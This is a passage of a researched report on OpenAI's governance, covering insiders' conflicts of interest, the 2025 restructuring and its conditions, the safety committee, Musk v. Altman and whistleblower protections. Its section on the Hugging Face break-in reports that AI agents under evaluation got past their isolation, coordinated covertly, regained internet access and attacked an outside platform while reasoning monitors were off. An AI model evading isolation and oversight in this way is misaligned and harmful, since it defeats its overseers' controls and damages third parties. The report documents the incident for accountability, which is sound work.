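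OpenAI gained too, because Cerebras gave it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 33.4 million shares at a thousandth of a cent each. All the shares together would cost about $334 and be worth $6.2 billion at the public sale price. OpenAI earned the right to the first 4.5 million by lending Cerebras $1 billion in January 2026. It earns the right to another 5.6 million once Cerebras' market value has averaged more than $40 billion for 30 days or OpenAI has made certain payments, whichever comes first. The rest depend on deliveries, and OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) noted that OpenAI can therefore collect a good part of the stake without spending the full $20 billion. The warrant counts somewhat in Altman's favour, because it comes at the expense of Cerebras' other shareholders, including him.

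Public accounts give far more detail about the deal's terms than about who at OpenAI proposed, negotiated and approved it. Altman gave a general answer at the trial, saying that he recuses himself from related-party transactions and lets the companies' boards decide, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage for The Verge.

The related-party pages of Cerebras' prospectus describe the order, the loan and the warrant without naming Altman. This is expected under the rules, because he is neither a director nor an officer of Cerebras and owns far less than 5% of it. An OpenAI prospectus might also omit his interest in Cerebras, because the SEC's Item 404 has a 10% threshold for insiders' combined stake. Cerebras was worth about $40 billion at the public sale price, so OpenAI's insiders would together need to own about $4 billion of Cerebras shares before the rule applied. Altman's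 one-third stake in Helion would be well above the threshold.

### Brockman, D'Angelo and Taylor

Altman is not the only OpenAI insider with outside interests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. He had invested no money of his own in the company, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). When Molo asked why he had not given most of the stake to the OpenAI nonprofit, Brockman said he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. That stake gives him the strong interest in OpenAI's success that Altman lacks. But he had also invested in Cerebras, Helion and the cloud company CoreWeave, all of which signed major partnerships with OpenAI. He owned the Cerebras shares at times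 when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026).

Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman himself. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's personal wealth. Altman mentioned this to Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office. Birchall told Musk by email that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and that Brockman might now have "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Molo asked Brockman if he felt loyal to Altman, and Brockman replied that he wasn't sure he would put it that way.

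Musk's lawyers used the arrangement to suggest that money had led Brockman to support the move to a for-profit company. It also matters for oversight, because until November 2023 Brockman chaired the board that supervised Altman. A chairman with a share in the chief executive's private investments gains when they do well, so he is poorly placed to judge whether one of them should get a contract.

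The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, lists Adam D'Angelo as a Cerebras shareholder, along with Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman's return. His holding may be small, but a director with any stake in Cerebras should have stayed out of a vote on a $20 billion order, and it is unclear whether he did.

The same critics point to Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and is also chief executive of Sierra, a start-up that makes AI customer service agents and is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The report card calls all of these links part of a pattern of self-dealing, which goes further than its evidence. The partnership gives Taylor a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that he used his position to get Sierra good terms. The conflict still weakens a safeguard that relies on the chairman to police other people's conflicts.

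Taylor also had a reason not to defend Altman. The *Journal* reported that some shareholders had privately suggested Taylor as Altman's successor, yet he praised Altman in public and supported him in court.

### How good is the defence?

Altman rejects the claims of self-dealing. He says that the board knew about his investments, that he recused himself, and that the companies' boards decided the terms. Taylor supported him on the first point in testimony, calling him "proactive and transparent", according to a *Journal* report in the Hindustan Times. Helion's spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal.

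The defence is strongest on final decisions about deals. Delaware law protects most insider deals that informed, disinterested directors have approved, and nobody at the trial showed that OpenAI had paid any of the nine companies more than a fair price. The best evidence that the safeguards can work is that OpenAI did not invest in the Helion funding round, although Altman wanted it to invest about $500 million.

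Recusal is a weaker safeguard before a final decision. Altman chose which of his companies to bring to OpenAI, and he recommended Helion to the board before stepping aside. He testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and computing power, and he did that work while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy. Anyone at OpenAI who compared Helion with other suppliers would have known what the chief executive thought of it. The staff who avoided the chat channel apparently felt that the recusal had not made it safe to speak freely.

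The disclosure that Taylor praised also went only to the board. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had worried about how little they knew of his investments, according to the *Journal*, so telling the new board was an improvement. The Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) reported that the new board created an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman, but that OpenAI never disclosed the committee's findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has ever changed or blocked a deal. The list of nine companies became public because a competitor sued and his lawyer showed it to a jury.

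Whether the arrangement was "standard" depends on how often the conflict arises. Recusal is common for a director with an occasional conflict, who can miss one meeting. It works much less well for a chief executive whose conflicts involve the company's main costs. Altman could sell his Helion shares, although it might be hard to find a buyer for a third of an unproven fusion company. OpenAI could instead give him shares of its own, so that he would bear some of the cost of a bad deal. Or it could refuse to deal with companies in which he has a large stake, though it might lose a useful supplier. OpenAI must keep a conflict policy under its agreement with the state attorneys general, and that policy could include any of these measures.

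The trial didn't settle the matter, because Musk's allegation of self-dealing failed with the rest of his late lawsuit.

### The House inquiry and the letter to the SEC

Republican officials took up the issue while the trial was under way. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits was inflating the value of companies in which the nonprofits' executives had stakes. He asked for a briefing from the OpenAI officer responsible for the audit committee, and for all documents since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. The deadline was 22 May.

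The inquiry's premise fits the Helion case only loosely. OpenAI signed a contract for power with Helion, but it did not make the $500 million investment that Comer's letter cites. Still, the documents Comer requested would show whether the safeguards worked. His letter was not a subpoena, so it did not by itself compel OpenAI to hand them over. The critics' report card still listed the investigation in October 2026, and no findings had become public by early December.

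Four days after Comer's letter, on the day Altman testified, ten Republican attorneys general led by Montana's Austin Knudsen wrote to the SEC. Their letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They asked the agency to examine OpenAI's filings especially strictly before it sold shares to the public, and to make sure that the filings disclosed conflicts and executives' transactions. They were concerned that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the pooled funds they hold included the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined to comment.

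Politics may have played a part in both requests. Comer had supported Musk's government cost-cutting work in 2025, and Musk's critics say he and other rivals of OpenAI are trying to turn regulators against it. But Altman is also an ally of President Trump. Whatever the senders' motives, both letters relied on the *Journal*'s reporting, and the main facts about Altman's stakes came out in sworn testimony.

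The public still can't see the documents that the attorneys general had asked the SEC to examine. OpenAI filed its draft IPO paperwork confidentially in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Confidential filing lets SEC staff review a company's disclosures before investors read them. The SEC may have pressed OpenAI privately on Altman's investments, but outsiders can't know.

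On 29 September Altman postponed the share sale until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). This delayed the prospectus, which must publicly disclose related-party transactions. It also delayed the danger to pension funds, since index funds don't have to buy shares that don't trade. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025 and will meanwhile have to keep raising money from private investors, who can ask about Altman's holdings before they invest.

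## OpenAI's nonprofit and the conditions set by two attorneys general

An agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dated 27 October 2025, requires OpenAI to keep a conflict-of-interest policy. The next day OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit at the top, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about a quarter of the shares. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, could have challenged the restructuring in court but allowed it in return for 20 concessions. Many of these concern who controls the company and who can stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

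### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. When it added a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit managed that arm and had a right to any profit above the cap on investors' returns. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI, describes these terms and puts the nonprofit's share of the equity in 2023 at only about 2%. The right to profits above the cap would be worth an immense sum if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, and nothing otherwise.

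In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become an ordinary minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 valued its stake at about $30 billion. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their influence over the business, because they supervise charities, not companies.

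On 5 May 2025, OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, although the company would still remove the caps on profits. When the restructuring closed in October, OpenAI's chairman wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the two attorneys general, and that the company and the public were better off as a result.

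| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit, as manager | The company's own board | The company's board, whose members the Foundation appoints and can remove |
| What comes first | The mission | At best, a balance between mission and profit | The mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| The nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
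| Who governs artificial general intelligence (AGI) | The nonprofit | No provision | The company, subject to the Foundation's safety powers |

Outsiders can't tell whether the charity got a fair price. It exchanged an uncertain claim on enormous future profits for a definite share of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its 26% stake, worth $130 billion, implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, so the warrant pays out only if the company reaches roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation as potentially the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success, and says that independent financial advisers helped the board, which approved the terms unanimously. Not For Private Gain says that nobody can compare the warrant with the old profit caps because OpenAI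 hasn't published the full terms of either.

The coalition also worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. It does, but the 26% stake has a similar effect, because any charity whose wealth consists of one company's shares gains when that company grows quickly. The attorneys general therefore needed conditions that exclude financial interests from some decisions.

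### How the conditions work

The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider interests beyond those of shareholders, but they normally decide how much weight to give each (Claims Journal, 2026). The California Department of Justice's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) removes that discretion on safety and security issues. On those issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

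A second safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's. A contract gives it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. It can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors.

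Suppose OpenAI has a new model that passes its internal tests, and a competitor is about to release a similar one. OpenAI would lose customers if it waited a month to do more tests. The company's directors are not allowed to consider the lost sales when they decide whether to wait, and if they wrongly decide to release the model, the committee can make them wait. When the same directors decide how much to spend on lobbying against a safety law, they can consider shareholders' returns as usual, unless lobbying counts as a safety issue. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" or its contract with the committee. The company had to give the contract to Bonta, so he at least knows how far the committee's powers extend.

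The Foundation also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carried one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required the support of Microsoft and about 84% of the shares held by employees and other investors, and the Foundation would then have chosen the replacement. The shareholders' power is therefore a modest threat, though a director who planned to vote against a very profitable release might still take it into account.

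The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that can elect directors. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker voting rights for itself or a headquarters outside California, it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice and all the material facts. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to seek a court order before the change takes effect, but no power to veto it.

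The other conditions resemble the ordinary rules for a listed company. They include a majority of independent directors, a conflict-of-interest policy, and committees of independent directors for audit, pay and nominations. The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year.

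The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring on condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete, so he could reopen the matter if it turned out to be false. He also reserved all his other rights. Employees, donors and members of the public are not parties to the agreement, so they can do little more than complain to him.

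### Compliance with the conditions

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the conditions one by one in early September 2026, ten months after the restructuring. It was written by people who had campaigned against the original plan, but it gave OpenAI credit where it found evidence of compliance. It often found no evidence either way, because the relevant documents are not public.

| Condition | Public evidence as of September 2026 |
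|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California | Met |
| The company publishes the OpenAI charter | Met, including the promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first |
| The Foundation approves major changes, with 21 days' notice of some | No sign of a change that would need approval or notice |
| The attorney general's office can meet OpenAI regularly | Dates and content are not public |
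| Independent directors run the audit, pay and nominations committees | OpenAI has not confirmed the members |
| A strong conflict-of-interest policy | OpenAI has not published the details |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and services it needs, free of charge | The agreement between them is not public |
| Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | No confirmation, though OpenAI would not be expected to announce it |

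The missing details about the conflict policy matter most in Sam Altman's case, because his investments in OpenAI's suppliers are worth billions. Bonta can ask to see the policy, but investors and the public have to trust that it covers Altman adequately.

The wording of OpenAI's mission is also disputed. Earlier tax filings described a mission of building AI safely, but the latest wording does not mention safety. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that this would make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. The memorandum explicitly names safety and security, and the charter lists long-term safety among its principles, which weakens his objection. But the charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so its principles are harder to enforce than the mission.

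The annual report is the easiest condition to check. In early September, the coalition found that the company had not published one, but the deadline was not until late October. The OpenAI Foundation's news page has since listed new grants and partnerships but no annual report. This is only weak evidence that the report wasn't published, because the company is responsible for it, not the Foundation. It is unclear whether the company met its first deadline.

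### Two boards with almost the same members

The Foundation's main power is to choose and dismiss the company's directors. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so most of the people with this power held it over themselves. OpenAI explained the overlap by saying it wanted the mission and commercial success to "advance together" and wanted to "avoid fragmented governance".

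After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI has some reason to fear fragmentation, and two separate boards could spend months arguing over matters the company has to settle within days. But directors who sit on both boards must be loyal to the Foundation's mission while also considering the company's shareholders, and they are unlikely to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if these directors became loyal mainly to the company.

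The memorandum only slightly addressed the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. It required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI increased the overlap by adding the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

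Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing advanced AI. He kept that government role, and the Foundation said that in it he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This keeps his loyalty to OpenAI from influencing the government's tests, but it also means that one of the government's best-qualified people for that work cannot do it.

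He was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by other critics, accepts that his appointment satisfied the condition, but calls it the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity after a summer of bad news about safety. The memorandum had referred to a "current" Foundation director, and OpenAI had said that a director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. Because OpenAI appointed a newcomer, no existing director had to give up a seat on the company's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

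In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His presence makes the committee better informed and less likely to accept weak arguments, but he has only one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board.

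The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board passes a test based on employment alone. But directors also don't count as independent if they have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, and the board itself decides who does. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and Taylor runs a start-up that is an OpenAI partner. The critics count a majority of the directors as having some tie to OpenAI's business. Being a customer is a milder conflict than owning a supplier, because a customer gains from a cheap and reliable product rather than a high price. It could still make a director reluctant to hold back a model his own company wants to use.

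### The committee that can halt a release

The best evidence that the conditions work is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its questions before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

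This testimony is evidence against the broadest criticism of OpenAI's structure. Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concluded that all three eventually put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. According to Kolter, OpenAI's committee sometimes delayed products that the company wanted to sell. But he did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, and a delay of a few days would be much weaker evidence than one of several months.

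Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano*. If the committee made that decision, it would be its most important intervention, but executives may have decided first.

The committee's weakness is its lack of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out money and run operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Kolter's committee therefore seems to depend on the company for information about the company's models, much as the board did in 2023.

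Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as a supervisor. Taylor may only have been explaining who does the research, which nobody expects the Foundation to do. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. A few full-time experts who answered to Kolter would cost very little compared with the Foundation's assets.

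### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious test of the conditions came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been evaluating how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. It meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

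OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests on 7 July. The agents then regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

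It is not known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the warnings in May, June or early July. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The company called the attack a "warning shot", promised stricter isolation for tests and more monitoring, and slowed its training of new models while it worked on new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's main document for deciding whether a model is safe dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and does not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

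The coalition lists the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of the break-in, and the evidence supports little more than that. The rule governs what directors may consider, and the decisions to continue the tests seem to have come from staff. Showing a breach would require board minutes or messages in which a director weighed safety against revenue. The break-in is stronger evidence of a gap in the conditions. The committee's best-defined power is to stop a release, but this model caused the damage during testing, before OpenAI had released it. The committee's general duty to oversee safety practices also covers testing, but its part-time members can act on that duty only if someone tells them what is happening.

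Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported his claim that the attack followed from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If a court agreed, it would be hard to believe the mission-only rule was working. But the suit alleges a public nuisance and breaches of a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices that applies to companies whether or not a charity controls them.

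### The Foundation's money

The Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets. A tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* valued its shares and warrant at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. It gave away about $41 million that year, or $1 for every $4,000 it owned. Almost all of this came from the People-First AI Fund, which awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

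Judging the Foundation on one year's giving is harsh, because it received its shares only two months before the year ended. It has since approved about $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has also committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which means reducing the risks of AI. Chronicle of Philanthropy noted after the first awards that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend this money. As a public charity, the Foundation does not have to spend about 5% of its assets each year, as a private foundation must, which in its case would be more than $8 billion.

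To give more, the Foundation would probably have to sell shares or borrow against them. It could sell some without losing control, since its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of shares, but it would then have a smaller vote if other shareholders tried to remove a director.

The memorandum has almost no provisions on grants. It obliges the Foundation's directors to serve the mission and the public, but it sets no minimum for spending and no procedure for grants that might help the company. The main safeguard is therefore the general ban on private benefit, which the attorney general and the IRS can both enforce. The Foundation's own board is the check before a grant is made, and nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company.

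The first grants raise little concern about conflicts of interest, because recipients could spend the money as they chose and owed OpenAI nothing in return. OpenAI did ask groups to apply with projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity, and AI literacy could create customers for ChatGPT.

RAISE US, a national nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, is a harder case. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have supported it from their business funds, while OpenAI's contribution came from the Foundation. If the company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's money saved OpenAI's shareholders an expense. OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity could shift an expense to the Foundation in the same way. OpenAI has not said whether its share would come from new stock, which would dilute all owners equally, or from the Foundation's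 stake.

The Foundation also plans to fund independent testing of AI models and new safety standards. According to the Foundation, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved from the company to lead this work. The field needs the money, but the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. A damaging test result could lower that price, so testers who hope for another grant may hesitate to report one. The Foundation could reduce the problem by letting a panel with no ties to OpenAI choose the testers and promising in advance that the testers may publish whatever they find.

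### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to get a court to decide a larger question, whether OpenAI had the right to become a business at all. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. When a charity accepts money for a particular purpose, the law can treat that money as held in trust, so that the people in charge may not use it for anything else. Musk argued that he had given money to a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had used it to build a company that made insiders and investors rich. OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its mission and argued that it needed a for-profit arm to pay for its research.

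In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which defeated his case without the jury having to choose between these accounts. A plaintiff must sue within a fixed number of years after he knew, or should have known, about the wrong. OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm in 2019 and Musk sued in 2024, so he had to persuade the jury that he had no good reason to suspect a breach until much later.

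The verdict did not settle whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, whether Altman or Brockman gained improperly, or whether the nonprofit received fair value in October 2025. Musk said he would appeal. Appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when, so he would have a better chance arguing that the judge applied the wrong legal test for whether he sued too late.

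The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so a finding that Musk sued too late does not bind them. Bonta can still act if OpenAI gave him false or incomplete information, or if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties from now on. Unless Musk's appeal succeeds, courts are unlikely to rule on whether the change from charity to company was lawful.

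## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of whistleblowers

The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI can act only on problems they know about, and the company's staff are usually the first to notice them. Until May 2024, staff who left OpenAI risked losing equity that could be worth far more than their salaries if they didn't promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat after a journalist exposed it. Lawmakers have since begun to protect AI staff who report dangers, but the new laws cover only some staff and some kinds of warning.

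### How the agreements worked

Start-ups pay their staff largely in equity, which vests in stages. Once a portion has vested, employees normally keep it, even if they leave for a competitor. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

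The threat was based on incorporation documents, obtained by Vox, for the company that held OpenAI's equity. Under one clause, departing employees lost their vested equity unless they signed a general release, which gives up the right to sue, within 60 days. Another clause let OpenAI reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. OpenAI also had absolute discretion over who could take part in tender offers, which are occasional opportunities for a private company's staff to sell their shares.

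In spring 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, had about $2 million in vested equity at stake.

| What the engineer does | Her equity | Her freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and stays silent | She keeps $2 million and can sell at the next tender offer | She can never criticise OpenAI or mention the agreement |
| Signs, then criticises OpenAI | She could lose all of it, at whatever it is worth by then | She has broken the agreement |
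| Refuses, and OpenAI cancels her equity | Nothing | She can criticise OpenAI |
| Refuses, and OpenAI bars her from tender offers | $2 million on paper, which she may be unable to sell for years | She can criticise OpenAI |

The financial cost of speaking would also have grown with OpenAI's valuation. Investors valued the company at about $80 billion in spring 2024 and $500 billion by October 2025. If the terms had stayed in force, the engineer would by then have had $12.5 million to lose, ignoring dilution.

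In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave the departing employee seven days to decide whether to sign its exit agreement. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that refusing to sign could affect her equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". When another departing employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be unable to sell it in future tender offers.

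### How the terms came out

The secrecy clause bound only people who had signed. Kokotajlo had refused, so he could say publicly that he had given up a large sum, and Piper named him in her report on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson about that, they said the statement "reflects reality."

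The next day Sam Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published documents that made this account harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling a departing employee to agree to a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Chief executives sign many papers that lawyers draft, so the signatures don't prove that Altman read the clauses. Kwon's position is weaker, because the letter he signed stated the threat openly. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether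 Altman's statements contradicted the documents.

In a court declaration filed in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements, according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit, so he is not a neutral witness.

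On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to CNBC, it promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce their non-disparagement terms, except in mutual agreements, where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. It dropped those terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that the company was releasing a majority of past employees. OpenAI made no firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had been eligible to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change.

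Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though with a weaker penalty for refusing them. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity, so departing employees who refused to sign lost severance pay but kept what they had already earned. McCandlish said that routine use of the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing them since June, and that it would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. The removal began only after OpenAI's terms had become a scandal. McCandlish added that signatories were free to say they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher,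 replied that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing it, and that Anthropic had since released him.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding people who want to report a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

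OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News. The whistleblowers' representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July to ask for swift enforcement.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa and longtime advocate for whistleblowers, took up the complaint. The Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quoted his view that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers' right to speak up and be paid for it. The SEC gives successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties, which could make up for lost equity. In his letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements might be stifling staff who wanted to make legally protected reports to regulators. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such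 reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but could not establish whether the agency was investigating.

The rule protects only reports about securities law. It would help an employee who told the SEC that OpenAI had misled investors about Altman's stake in Helion, but not one who told a newspaper that a new model was dangerous.

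### Risks that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal statutes protect reports of particular wrongs, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as an exception. A researcher might believe that a model about to go on sale could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If no law forbids the sale, she has no violation to report, and in most states she has little protection if the company fires her for warning about it.

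The same problem affects reports of conflicts of interest, because having one is usually legal. Altman owned a large part of Helion when he recommended it to OpenAI's board, and he probably broke no law by doing so. An employee who objected would have had little protection, so the colleagues who avoided the internal chat channel about Helion had good reason to be cautious.

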